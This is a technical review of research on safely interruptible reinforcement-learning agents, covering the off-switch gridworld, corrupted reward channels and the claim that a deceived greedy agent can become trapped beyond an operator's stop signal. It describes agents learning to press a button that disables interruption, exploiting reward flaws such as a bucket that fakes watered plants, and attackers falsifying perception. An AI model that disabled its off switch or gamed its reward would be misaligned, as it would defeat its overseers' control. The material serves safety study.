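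| Algorithm | Response to overrides | Behaviour in the simulated-check environment | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Ignore them | Choose the real task, exploit the flaw everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Avoids states where they occur | Chooses the simulation, exploits the flaw everywhere | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Avoids triggering them | Chooses the real task, exploits the flaw only there | 2.7 |

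An agent that always chose the real task and did it properly would average 1.8, but none of the algorithms learned to do so.

All these results assume that the learner records the action that took place. If it records the action it intended, one entry in its table again covers two different events. With γ = 0, the estimate for an intended action a in a state where people always signal a stop converges to

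(1 − θ) · r(s, a) + θ · r(s, forced action)

which depends on θ even though the agent sees the state perfectly. The override has become part of the environment, which Langlois and Everitt note is possible only if it depends on nothing but the policy's choice in the current state. A supervisor who inspects the entire policy does not fit, because the same intended action in the same state may then have different results as other parts of the policy change.

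### The off-switch gridworld

This bookkeeping determined the result of a well-known experiment in the off-switch environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent has to walk through a narrow warehouse corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing one point per step. One cell in the corridor interrupts the agent with probability 50 per cent and holds it there until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the interruption, but the agent has to take a detour to press it.

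The reward strongly favours pressing the button. If the direct route took 10 steps and the detour 4 more, the agent would average about (40 − 100)/2 = −30 on the direct route and 36 if it pressed the button. The designers wanted an agent that ignored the button, so they scored agents with a separate safety measure that counts the reward only in episodes without an interruption. The detour can only lower this score. The designers admit that the measure only approximates safe interruptibility and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

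Two deep reinforcement learning agents trained for a million steps each. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning with a neural network. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight to the goal. The plots show a gap of only about 4 points between them, which is what an agent would lose by taking a four-step detour. Each curve averages the best 15 of 20 runs.

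Although the environment's description has the interruption hold the agent in place, the software did this by replacing the agent's action, as in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme. When an agent tried to go left in the interruption cell, the software changed its action to "up", which left it where it was. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only because the designers changed their code to make it learn from "up". If it had learned from "left", moving left in the corridor would have appeared to fail half the time, and pressing the button would have appeared to fix that.

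When Langlois and Everitt repeated the experiment with tabular algorithms, virtual Sarsa, which in theory should ignore the button, became more likely to press it late in training. They attributed this to the constant learning rate, since individual runs kept switching between the two strategies. The agent could see the entire grid in both experiments, so the results are evidence about the update rule and the action log but don't test how aliasing affects either.

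### Rewards misread during an interruption

The reward signal can also mislead the learner. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a garden in which the agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered. The agent can also step into a bucket, which makes every plant look watered to it. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced a model for such cases, the corrupted-reward MDP, which separates the true reward from the one the learner receives.

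The effect on interruptibility depends on the source of the error. If the false reward depends only on the state and the action, the update is still independent of θ, so the agent has dynamic safe interruptibility but learns the wrong task. If the interruption causes the error, the update can depend on θ. Suppose a counter at the warehouse door credits the robot with a box whenever it comes in, including when staff shut it down in the rain and wheel it inside. A shutdown by staff then earns a false reward of 1, while a shutdown the robot chooses earns nothing because nobody is there to wheel it in. The estimated value of shutting down therefore depends on how many of the shutdowns staff imposed, and hence on θ. This happens even if the robot knows the state perfectly and the log of actions is correct.

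According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Everitt and colleagues' main remedy was to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other sources, such as a person's judgement, as well as from the signal it receives there. The agent can then notice when the sources disagree and discard the false reading. For the warehouse robot, a stock count at the end of the day would work as another source, provided that staff don't also take it from the counter at the door.

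## A deceived agent in a state where it cannot be stopped

Ambiguous observations do their damage during learning. Åslund and colleagues start instead from an agent that has learned its task correctly. Its sensors then begin to mislead it, and it ends up somewhere its operators cannot stop it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some states are uninterruptible, meaning that the operator's stop signal cannot take effect there.
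2. An agent's perception can fail after training, so that it mistakes one state for another.
3. A fully greedy agent always responds to the same observation with the same action. If that action is wrong for the state the agent is really in, and leaves it there, the agent repeats it.
4. The agent may therefore never return to a state where the operator can stop it.

Åslund and colleagues make the first claim cautiously. They accept that operators can interrupt an agent in most states and that the remaining states need not be dangerous, but say that some may be, especially if somebody is trying to steer the agent into one. For the second claim, they use "adversary" broadly to cover perception errors, disturbances in the environment and software bugs as well as malicious attackers. They cite the discovery that changing a few pixels can make a neural network classify a turtle as a rifle.

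Orseau and Armstrong's earlier proof for Q-learning requires a base policy that becomes greedy in the limit, because an agent that keeps acting at random never quite reaches the optimal value. Åslund and colleagues conclude that earlier work implicitly set the probability of a deceived agent escaping a state where it cannot be stopped to zero, by requiring optimal behaviour with probability one.

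### False traffic reports

In the paper's example, a self-driving car gets traffic news by radio, and an attacker broadcasts false reports of jams on the large roads. A greedy car avoids these roads and takes whichever route looks fastest, perhaps a tiny forest road where the attacker is waiting to ambush it. If the car instead picks another sensible route with probability ε, the attacker can no longer be sure where it will go. But the car then takes the fastest route only with probability 1 − ε.

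Randomness protects this car by making it hard to predict, which helps only if the attacker must choose the ambush site in advance. In Åslund and colleagues' formal example, the agent enters the dangerous state almost every time, and randomness only helps it get out again. This way out matters even without an attacker, since a broken camera can also trap a greedy agent.

### Susceptible and infected MDPs

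To model the failure, Åslund and colleagues use a problem that changes at some time t₀. Let O(oₛ | a, s) be the probability that the agent receives the correct observation oₛ when it arrives in state s after action a. Then

O(oₛ | a, s) = 1 for every state s, if t < t₀

O(oₛ | a, s) < 1 for at least one state s, if t ≥ t₀

Before t₀, the problem is called a susceptible MDP. The agent sees its state correctly, so the usual theory applies. From t₀ on, it is called an infected MDP, a type of POMDP. Only the observations change, while the rewards and the effects of actions stay the same.

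This definition includes a camera that misreads one state once in a thousand steps. A permanent trap requires a far worse fault, because a greedy agent can leave as soon as it gets one correct reading. If one correct action is enough to escape and the sensors are right in 2 per cent of steps, the agent makes an average of 49 wrong moves before it does. The argument therefore applies more to persistent errors, such as a stuck sensor, a software bug or a sustained attack, than to ordinary noise.

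### A trap with three states

Åslund and colleagues illustrate the trap with three states and two ordinary actions, a and b:

| State | Action a | Action b | Can the operator stop the agent here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Goes to y, earns 15 | Stays in x, earns −1 | No |
| y | Goes to z, earns 0.1 | Goes to x, earns 0.1 | Yes |
| z | Stays in z, earns −30 | Goes to y, earns 16 | No |

An interruption in y forces a third action, c, which earns no reward. Strictly speaking, y is a pair of states, one with a stop signal from the operator and one without.

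The best policy without interruptions is to alternate between y and z, taking a in y and b in z. The agent then earns 0.1 + 16 = 16.1 every two steps, an average of 8.05 a step. Alternating between y and x earns slightly less, 7.55 a step.

Now suppose that from t₀ on, z looks exactly like y. The agent takes a in y and arrives in z as usual, but its observation still indicates y. It therefore takes a again, loses 30 points and stays in z. Each later observation is the same, so it keeps taking a and losing 30 points a step. Its Q-values are still correct for y, and b would still take it out of z at once, but it never takes b, and the operator can't force it to.

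### What randomness costs

Suppose the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ψ and the other one with probability ψ. Once z looks like y, the greedy action keeps the agent in z, so it escapes with probability ψ at each step. Because there are only two actions, raising the probability of escape lowers the probability of the action that would be best if the sensors were working by the same amount.

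The randomness also has a cost before any infection, since the agent sometimes takes a in z by accident and loses 30 points. If it does this too often, going to x becomes the better choice. Let D be the value of being in z minus the value of being in x. With probability 1 − ψ the agent takes the right action and returns to y, earning 16 from z or 15 from x, so z is ahead by 1. With probability ψ it stays where it is, earning −30 in z or −1 in x, which puts z behind by 29, and D applies again at the next step. So

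D = (1 − ψ) − 29ψ + γψD, which gives D = (1 − 30ψ)/(1 − γψ)

Because the denominator is always positive, going to z is better than going to x only while ψ is below 1/30, whatever the discount factor. Åslund and colleagues observe that such a threshold must exist but do not give its value. With ε-greedy exploration and two actions, ψ is half of ε, so the threshold for ε is 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent.

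Below the threshold, a round trip from y takes 1 + 1/(1 − ψ) steps on average and earns 16.1 − 31ψ − ψ²/(1 − ψ). The table shows the average reward per step while perception works and how long the trap lasts once z looks like y.

| ψ | Average reward per step before infection | Average number of losing steps before escape | Probability of still being trapped after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.05 | No escape | 100% |
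| 0.01 | 7.86 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.02 | 7.66 | 49 | 13% |
| 0.03 | 7.47 | 32 | 5% |

At ψ = 0.02, the agent loses about 0.39 points per step to randomness for as long as it operates. It loses an average of 49 × 30 = 1,470 points in a trap, as much as it loses to randomness over roughly 3,800 steps of normal running. If infections are much rarer than one every 3,800 steps, the agent loses more to this precaution than to a typical trap, though a greedy agent's losses would have no limit.

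Above the threshold, the best action in y is b, which also leads out of z, so an infection that makes z look like y no longer traps the agent. An attacker would have to make x look like y instead, and there the agent loses only 1 point a step by repeating its mistake. Ordinary Q-learning would not switch to b, because the maximum in its update assumes that the agent will act greedily from the next step on. Åslund and colleagues replace the maximum with an operation that accounts for the agent's continuing randomness.

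The example favours randomness because there is only one non-greedy action and it works immediately. If the agent had ten actions and shared ψ = 0.02 equally among the nine non-greedy ones, with only one of them leading out, it would lose about 449 steps on average instead of 49. If it still had two actions but had to take the non-greedy one twice in a row to get out, the average wait would be 2,550 steps. The remedy that Åslund and colleagues propose must address how an agent should distribute its random actions and how it can avoid the disastrous ones.

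### An escape that lasts one step

When the trapped agent finally takes b, it moves to y, where the operator can stop it. But its policy has not changed, so with ψ = 0.02 it goes straight back to z 98 per cent of the time. If nobody intervenes, its average reward after infection is about −28.5 a step, only slightly better than a greedy agent's −30.

Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on the operator, who can act in only about one step in fifty. An operator who notices half of these opportunities will need two opportunities on average, and each missed one is usually followed by another 49 losing steps. The operator also has to recognise that something is wrong while the agent is in y, where it looks perfectly normal.

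An attacker may interfere with the operator too. Åslund and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controls a car's playlist could add music that encourages speeding, so the person in the car becomes less willing to intervene and doesn't realise why. If the attack on the operator succeeds, random actions free the agent from the trap only briefly.

### An agent that keeps learning

The calculations so far assume that the agent's Q-values stay fixed after infection. If the agent is still learning and still receives the true rewards, it can escape the trap without randomness.

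With γ = 0.9, after long training in the susceptible MDP, Q-learning estimates the value of a in y at about 76.3 and that of b at 75.4, a difference of 0.9. In the trap, the agent takes a, loses 30 points and sees what looks like y again. The update therefore pulls its estimate for a towards −30 + 0.9 × 76.3 = 38.7, which is 37.6 below the current estimate. If the learning rate is 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken a after seeing y, each losing step lowers the estimate by about 37.6/n. The estimate for a therefore falls below the estimate for b after about 0.9n/37.6 losing steps, or 2.4 per cent of n.

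An agent with 10,000 past visits starts to prefer b after about 240 steps, by which time it has lost 7,200 points. With a million past visits, it needs about 24,000 steps. With fewer than roughly 2,000, learning frees the agent sooner than a ψ of 0.02 would. The agent may fall back into the trap for a few steps while its other estimates adjust, but it eventually learns to take b whenever it sees y. It then alternates between y and x, earning 7.55 points a step without the operator's help.

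Recovery takes so long because the learning rate shrinks, as the convergence proofs require. With a constant rate of 0.01, the agent would recover after three losing steps. An agent that continually adapts to a changing world might well use a constant rate, but Orseau and Armstrong's theorem would then no longer cover it. Åslund and colleagues' convergence theorem applies only if "the MDP stays susceptible", so it does not establish what an agent learns after infection.

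There is some experimental evidence on recovery, though from agents that nobody interrupted. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, attacked agents that were learning to play the Atari games Breakout and Pong with deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The attacker used the network's weights to calculate tiny pixel changes that would push the network towards a wrong action, but could not change the score. The attacks began once the agents were playing near their best.

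When the attacker altered 20 or 40 per cent of the observations, the agents' scores fell for a while and then recovered. At 80 and 100 per cent, the agents had not recovered by the end of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the agents began to recover only when their stored experience, which they learned from in random batches, contained enough altered observations. The results partly support the objection from continued learning, but correct rewards did not ensure recovery in the time available. The attack was harder to learn from than the fixed confusion of z with y, because the attacker could recalculate the changes as the network adapted.

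### When the trap is permanent

The agent stays trapped forever only if its rewards are also wrong or it has stopped learning, and wrong rewards are not always enough. Suppose the faulty sensor also determines the reward, so that the agent receives 0.1 each time it takes a in z, as it would in y. Its estimate for a still falls because it no longer receives the 16 points that used to follow. The agent escapes after a number of steps equal to about 13 per cent of its past visits, which is about five times as long as with true rewards.

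To hold the agent permanently, the false reward would have to be at least 7.54 points a step. The estimate for a would then settle at 7.54/(1 − 0.9) = 75.4 or more and never drop below the estimate for b. An attacker would therefore have to fake almost all of the agent's normal reward. An accident could also produce a false reward this large. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

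They also prove that if there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can reliably learn the true ones. For every possible world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, but the corruption makes the agent's observations identical. The true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in. In the worst case, every policy falls short of the best possible reward by at least half as much as the worst policy does. The shower robot might suspect that its reward in the shower is false, but it cannot rule out that this reward is real and the one for baking cakes is false.

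Everitt and colleagues get positive results only by limiting the corruption, for example by assuming that the reward is certainly correct in some states, such as the laboratory where engineers built the agent. This assumption does little to help an agent that can't return to the laboratory.

If the agent has stopped learning, it stays trapped in z even when its rewards are correct, because it no longer uses them. A manufacturer that tests a policy and then ships it unchanged would produce such an agent. The original problem of safe interruptibility hardly arises here, since the agent cannot learn to resist interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong note that one could train an agent until it reaches the optimal policy and then add the interruption scheme. An agent that keeps learning can learn to leave z, but it can also learn to resist interruptions.

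A frozen agent might still escape if it had a little memory. In the three-state example, taking a in y always leads to z. If the agent remembers that it has just taken a in y without an interruption, and sees y again, it can tell that something is wrong and try the other action. Åslund and colleagues' worst-case assumption rules out such reasoning, but in this example an attacker can't keep such an agent in z while showing it believable observations. After a in y, the only believable observation is z, and an agent that sees z takes b and leaves. An attacker could deceive the agent more easily if actions sometimes failed, because seeing y twice in a row would be unremarkable.

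### Extending the reach of the stop signal

The argument matters in practice only if machines enter dangerous states where nobody can stop them. Åslund and colleagues concede that most states are interruptible, but they don't estimate how often the exceptions occur. They do mention that no stop signal can travel faster than light. Over interplanetary distances, any stop signal from Earth would arrive minutes late. On Earth, tunnels and gaps in radio coverage are more likely causes. Sometimes the signal arrives but the machine is unable to obey, like a car sliding on ice, and random actions would do little good there either.

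If the only problem in z is that the signal can't get through, designers could make loss of contact trigger an interruption instead of making the agent act at random. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme allows automatic interruptions that depend on the agent's history, so designers could have the operator's equipment send a regular "all clear" and make the agent switch to the interruption policy when it has heard nothing for some time. The agent would then be interruptible in z.

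In the three-state example, suppose that ten steps of silence force the agent to take b. A greedy agent with working sensors is never out of contact for more than one step, so before an infection it still earns 8.05 a step. After an infection, the agent loses at most about 300 points before it returns to y, compared with an average of 1,470 when it relies on a ψ of 0.02. It would still go back to z unless the operator then stopped it, but the operator would know from the silence that something had gone wrong.

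This remedy requires an interruption policy that is safe in a state the agent can't identify. Taking b happens to work in z, but an agent that took b in x would stay there and lose a point each step. Standing still is often a reasonable default, but on the forest road it is what the ambusher wants. The "all clear" also has to reach the agent through a channel the infection hasn't affected, and an attacker who can forge that signal can keep the interruption from starting.

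Designers could also keep the agent out of z by making it always go to x. It would then receive a reward of 7.55 a step, only 0.11 less than with ψ = 0.02, and confusing z with y would do no harm because the agent would never be in z. For a known danger, that looks better than permanent randomness, and extending the signal's reach looks better still if there is a safe interruption policy. But both require somebody to work out in advance where the agent could get stuck or what it should do there. Random actions don't require that knowledge, so they are most useful against traps that nobody has foreseen.

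## Permanent randomness as a remedy

The simplest way to keep an agent random forever is to hold ε at a positive value instead of letting it shrink to zero. Åslund and colleagues found several problems with this. Depending on how the agent picks its random actions, learning may not settle on a single set of Q-values. An attacker may be able to plan for the agent's random actions as well as its usual ones. And if the agent is at the edge of a cliff, a random action can send it over the edge. The researchers built a more careful version that addresses these problems and still lets people interrupt the agent.

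### Randomness that fades and randomness that stays

Exploration for the sake of learning can fade, but protection against deception has to last. Åslund and colleagues therefore split ε into two parts:

ε = ε_learning + ε_robustness

The learning part shrinks to zero, and the robustness part stays at a constant value, ε∞.

ε is an awkward measure of how random an agent is, because a random pick may happen to be the greedy action. With |A| actions, this happens in one out of |A| random picks, so the probability that an ε-greedy agent takes a non-greedy action is

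ψ = ε − ε/|A|

With four actions and ε = 0.08, ψ is 0.06. Its long-run value is ψ∞, and the agent has to meet four requirements:

1. It visits every state, and tries every action there, infinitely often.
2. In the limit, there is a single best solution for it to learn.
3. ψ approaches ψ∞.
4. Until then, ψ stays between its starting value and ψ∞.

If ψ∞ is zero, this is the usual requirement that an agent keep exploring forever and become greedy in the limit. If ψ never settles, the agent may have no fixed target to learn. In the three-state example, the best action in y changes when ψ crosses 1/30, so if ψ alternated between 2 and 5 per cent from one step to the next, the best policy would change at every step.

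### Which averages converge

To account for the agent's lasting randomness, Åslund and colleagues replace the maximum in Q-learning's update with an average over the next actions:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·avg Q(s′, a′)]

The average describes only the base policy and doesn't depend on θ, so the agent keeps the dynamic safe interruptibility that El Mhamdi and colleagues defined. The agent does not meet Orseau and Armstrong's original definition, even in the weak sense, because an agent that is random forever keeps losing a little reward. Åslund and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to adapt the older definition of optimality to use it.

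The average also has to be a non-expansion, which means that it never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values it is based on:

|avg Q′ − avg Q| ≤ max |Q′(a) − Q(a)|

The update multiplies the average by γ, which is below 1. If two agents start with different tables of Q-values, each full round of expected updates therefore brings the tables closer together, so there is only one table on which learning can settle. (The published definition has an extra factor below 1 on the right-hand side. Even the ordinary maximum would fail that test, and the proofs use the version above.)

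Boltzmann exploration, a common method, fails the test unless it is completely greedy or completely random. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), so a larger β makes the agent greedier. With β = 1 and two actions worth 0 and 2, the agent picks the better one 88 per cent of the time, and the average value is 1.76. If the estimate for the better action rises by 1, to 3, the agent picks it 95 per cent of the time, and the average rises by 1.10, to 2.86. Even after discounting with γ = 0.95, the change is 1.04, which is still larger than the change in the estimate, so errors can grow as they spread from state to state. Åslund and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Kavosh Asadi and Michael Littman that learning with this average can have two different end points.

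Rank-based exploration ranks the actions by Q-value and gives the action at rank i a fixed probability T(i), regardless of the gaps between the values. ε-greedy exploration is the special case in which every rank after the first has the same probability. Rank-based exploration passes the test because if no Q-value changes by more than d, the value at each rank changes by at most d, and so does the average of those values weighted by T(i).

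Mellowmax, which Asadi and Littman proposed as a replacement for Boltzmann exploration, uses a different average:

mm(Q) = (1/ω)·log[(1/|A|)·Σ exp(ωQ(a))]

With ω = 1, the mellowmax operator, mm, gives 1.43 for actions worth 0 and 2, and 2.36 for actions worth 0 and 3. Its output rises by 0.92 when the second action's value rises by 1, so the change is smaller than the change in the input, as the test requires. The agent still chooses actions with the Boltzmann formula, but recalculates β in each state so that the expected Q-value of its choice equals mm(Q). As ω grows, the agent approaches a greedy policy.

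Åslund and colleagues prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa converge for any average that passes the test, and that ordinary Sarsa does too if nobody interrupts it. The other conditions are much the same as in Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, including correct perception throughout, except that the agent need not become greedy.

### Leaving an attacker without a plan B

Suppose an agent takes its greedy action 94 per cent of the time and its second-best action the other 6 per cent. However many actions it has, an attacker only needs to prepare for two of them. Åslund and colleagues therefore want the agent to spread its randomness evenly. They call one policy more "contingency-resilient" than another if ψ is the same but the probabilities of the non-greedy actions vary less. The measure is

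σ² = average of [π(a | o) − ψ/(|A| − 1)]²

over all observations o and all non-greedy actions a. The preprint, from May 2018, has the comparison the wrong way round, with the larger variance counting as more resilient. Åslund and colleagues corrected this a month later in a longer version, Henrik Åslund's master's thesis at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

By this measure, ε-greedy exploration is ideal because σ is zero. Mellowmax does badly because the only way to even out its non-greedy actions is to lower ω, which makes the whole policy more random and also raises ψ.

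### Keeping random actions away from the edge

An ε-greedy agent with a constant ε takes every action with probability at least ε/|A|, including unsafe ones. Åslund and colleagues call an action unsafe if its reward is at or below a threshold the designers choose. An agent explores completely safely in the limit if the probability of unsafe actions goes to zero. It explores "practically" safely if the designers can make that probability arbitrarily small by increasing the penalty.

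Rank-based exploration can be completely safe if the lowest ranks get a long-run probability of zero. In a gridworld with a rectangular cliff, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, Åslund and colleagues set only the fifth rank to zero. This works if at most one action is unsafe in any square. If the designers don't know the number of unsafe actions, they can combine rank-based exploration with mellowmax. The agent takes the greedy action with a fixed probability T(1) and divides the rest among the other actions by mellowmax, so an action with a very low Q-value gets very little probability.

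The table compares the strategies in an invented example where a robot on a loading dock can reverse (with a Q-value of 10), turn left (8), turn right (6) or drive forward off the edge (−40). Each strategy takes a non-greedy action 6 per cent of the time, and the combined strategy uses ω = 0.5. The last column gives σ for this one observation.

| Strategy | Reverse | Turn left | Turn right | Drive forward | σ, in percentage points |
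|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.08 | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Rank-based, top two only | 94% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Rank-based, lowest rank at zero | 94% | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Mellowmax alone | 94% | 5.7% | 0.3% | Almost 0 | 2.6 |
| Combined | 94% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.08% | 1.4 |

With the combined strategy, the robot drives off the dock about once in 1,200 visits, compared with once in 50 for ε-greedy exploration. If driving forward were worth −400 instead of −40, its probability would fall to about 0.009 per cent, roughly a tenth of what it was, so the expected loss per visit would stay at about 0.03 points. The probability doesn't fall faster because the strategy recalculates β to meet its mellowmax target, and the harsher penalty leads to a lower β.

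A larger ω would make falls rarer, but it would also concentrate the remaining randomness on the better actions. As ω approaches zero, the strategy becomes ε-greedy. The most contingency-resilient versions are therefore the closest to ε-greedy, which Åslund and colleagues rejected because of the cliff.

### Staying random and still obeying stops

An agent under interruption also has to keep exploring, which is why θ may only rise slowly. For ε-greedy exploration with a permanent part, Åslund and colleagues use

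ε = ε∞ + (1 − ε∞)·c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the current observation. If ε∞ = 0, and therefore ψ∞ = 0, these are exactly Orseau and Armstrong's schedules. The rank-based version applies the same formula to each rank below the first, so that T(k) declines from its starting value T₀(k) to its long-run value T∞(k):

T(k) = T∞(k) + (1 − T∞(k))·T₀(k)/√n

The greedy action gets whatever probability is left.

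If every action keeps some probability for good, θ can rise faster:

θ = 1 − c′/n

The worst case is again a state where somebody signals a stop on every visit. To try a particular action on the nth visit, the agent must disregard the stop, with probability c′/n, and then pick that action, with probability at least some fixed p > 0. The sum of pc′/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries the action infinitely often. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the probability of exploring also shrinks, so θ can't rise this fast.

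With c′ = 0.5 and a stop on every visit, an agent on the slower schedule disregards about 99 of its first 10,000 stops, while one on the faster schedule disregards about 5. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, suggested replacing such slow schedules with deception, so that during an interruption the agent believes it is still acting and earning rewards.

However, the faster schedule leaves very little exploration. Suppose a non-greedy action has a lasting probability of 2 per cent. Over those 10,000 visits, the agent would try it about twice on the slower schedule but only 0.1 times on the faster one, where the expected number of tries would not reach one until after more than 10⁴³ visits. The theorem guarantees infinitely many tries in infinite time, but in practice the agent would hardly learn anything from lasting randomness in a place where people always stop it,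 though this matters little where stops are rare.

### Two ways to be virtuously safe

Åslund and colleagues call a learning agent virtuously safe if:

1. its ψ approaches the chosen ψ∞;
2. its exploration strategy is contingency-resilient;
3. it explores completely or practically safely in the limit;
4. it has dynamic safe interruptibility;
5. its Q-values converge to those that are correct for its own lasting randomness.

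They prove two theorems, one for each way of building such an agent. Both assume that the agent uses Q-learning or Safe-Sarsa and that all the conditions for convergence hold. The table shows what else the designers must do.

| | Rank-based strategy | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of unsafe actions | The largest number in any state next to a danger | At least two actions are always safe |
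| Treatment of unsafe actions | Long-run probability of zero for that many of the lowest ranks | A harsh enough penalty |
| Even spread | Roughly equal probabilities for the other ranks below the first | A small but positive ω |
| Interruptions | Example schedule: θ = 1 − c′/√n | Example schedule: θ = 1 − c′/n |
| What the agent learns | The best ranking of actions in each state, given the fixed probabilities | The Q-values for the chosen T(1) and ω |

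### Safe only if the agent sees correctly

Neither theorem covers learning after perception fails or gives the agent's chance of escaping a trap. One could calculate that chance for an agent that stops learning when the infection begins, because it keeps the same action probabilities for each observation.

Contingency resilience does not measure how quickly an agent can escape, because it only compares variances. Suppose the robot is stuck somewhere that looks like the dock, and turning left is the way out. The ε-greedy agent is more resilient than the rank-based agent that uses only its top two actions, but it takes 50 steps on average to get out, compared with about 17. Dividing ψ evenly does improve the worst case, because every action then has a probability of at least ψ/(|A| − 1), and no other division gives the least likely action more. A guaranteed minimum probability would tell designers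 how long an agent might be trapped when a single correct action is enough to free it. The variance is also an average over all observations, whereas an attacker needs only one observation for which the agent's random actions are predictable.

Safe exploration can trap an agent in a state where it can't be interrupted, which permanent randomness is supposed to prevent. Suppose the robot sometimes ends up in a sunken bay next to the dock, where the stop signal doesn't reach it, and can leave only by driving forward. A camera fault then makes the bay look like the dock, so the robot believes that driving forward would take it over the edge. With ε-greedy exploration, it drives forward 2 per cent of the time and leaves the bay after an average of 50 steps. With the combined strategy, it needs about 1,200. If the lowest-ranked action has zero probability, it never leaves.

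The robot can't tell the real dock from the bay, so its probability of driving off the dock is the same as its probability of escaping from the bay, p. Suppose it loses 50 points more by driving off the dock than by reversing, loses 5 points for each step in the bay, and visits the dock N times for every time it gets stuck in the bay. For each time it gets stuck, it loses on average 50pN points to falls and 5/p to being stuck. The total is lowest at p = 1/√(10N), which is 1 per cent if N is 1,000 and 0.1 per cent if N is 100,000. But designers who could estimate N would already know about the bay, and could extend the signal or keep the robot out.

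The opposite fault is worse. If the robot mistakes the dock for the bay, its greedy action is to drive forward, and it goes over the edge 94 per cent of the time. Åslund and colleagues note in the thesis that an infected agent may still end up in an unsafe state.

There are problems even with correct perception:

- **Falls never stop completely.** The rank-based agent must try every action infinitely often, including the unsafe ones. If the robot begins with a 25 per cent chance of driving off the dock and this shrinks as 1/√n, it falls about 50 times in its first 10,000 visits and another 50 times in the next 30,000. The probability of a fall goes to zero, but the number of falls has no limit.
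- **A fatal fall breaks the proof.** Åslund and colleagues count actions that destroy the agent or leave it stuck as unsafe. But the convergence theorem requires the agent to be able to get from any state to any other, so it covers only accidents from which the agent can recover. A simulator that resets the robot after each fall meets this condition. A real loading dock may not.
- **Low ranks are not always the unsafe ones.** To identify unsafe actions by their Q-values, the thesis converts a negative reward threshold r† into the Q-value threshold r†/(1 − γ), based on an inequality that is the wrong way round. With r† = −10 and γ = 0.9, the Q-value threshold is −100. A fall that costs 20 points and ends the task has a Q-value of −20, so it would count as safe. Even with the inequality corrected, an action that causes damage now and earns a lot afterwards can have a high Q-value.

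The rank-based design also depends on the designers accurately counting the unsafe actions. If they allow for one and the robot comes to a corner with two, it takes one of them 3 per cent of the time. Allowing for two everywhere removes possible ways out in places where nothing is unsafe. The probabilities can vary with the observation, so the agent could be more careful near known dangers, but it would have to recognise those dangers with the same sensors that may be giving it false readings.

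### The friend-or-foe experiment

Åslund and colleagues labelled their preprint as work in progress, and neither it nor the thesis includes any experiments. Their proofs cover agents that store Q-values in a table, but they say that practical agents need neural networks. The weaknesses of those networks are the reason for studying deception. Nobody seems to have tested the full construction since.

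The "friend or foe" environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* has been cited as evidence that randomness helps against adversaries. An agent enters a room with two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the white room, the reward is in a random box. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past ones and puts the reward there. In the red room, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. The best strategy is to stick to one box in the green room and to choose at random in the red one.

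The designers trained A2C and Rainbow in each room separately. A2C learned a random policy where it needed one and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. In the red room, Rainbow learned to walk up into a wall and keep bumping into it until its ε-greedy exploration happened to move it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first, but less well as the designers lowered ε from 1 to 0.01.

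The paper shows the returns only as curves, but one can estimate the delay. Two of the four moves are sideways, so at ε = 0.1 the agent moves sideways in 5 per cent of steps and waits about 20 steps for such a move. At ε = 0.01 it would wait about 200 steps, but an episode lasts at most 100, so it would make no sideways move in about 61 per cent of episodes.

The result shows that an agent can lose its protection against a predictive opponent as it becomes greedy. This supports the example of the car and the false traffic reports, where the attacker has to guess the route. It provides much less support for the argument about traps, because the opponent moves the reward without altering the agent's view of the room, and there are no interruptions. The amount of randomness is also very different. In the red room, the agent needs to choose each box half the time. If it chose its favourite box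 98 per cent of the time, the opponent would almost always put the reward in the other one, and the agent would find it in only about 2 per cent of episodes.

Other researchers have found that an agent can do better by predicting the foe than by acting randomly. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) adapted the red room so that one box is worth 50 points and the other −50. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) extended these tests. In a simplified version without walking, a Q-learner that ignored the foe ended at about −20 points. An agent that tracked the foe's recent choices averaged 0, the same as choosing at random. An agent that modelled the foe as a learner with its own goals reached about 40.

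When that last agent had to walk to the boxes, randomness lowered its score. Gallego and colleagues report that, with one choice of learning rates, its mean rewards were about 48, 43 and 15 for starting exploration rates of 1, 10 and 50 per cent. However, the agent could observe the foe's past moves, and an agent with corrupted perception may not have that information.

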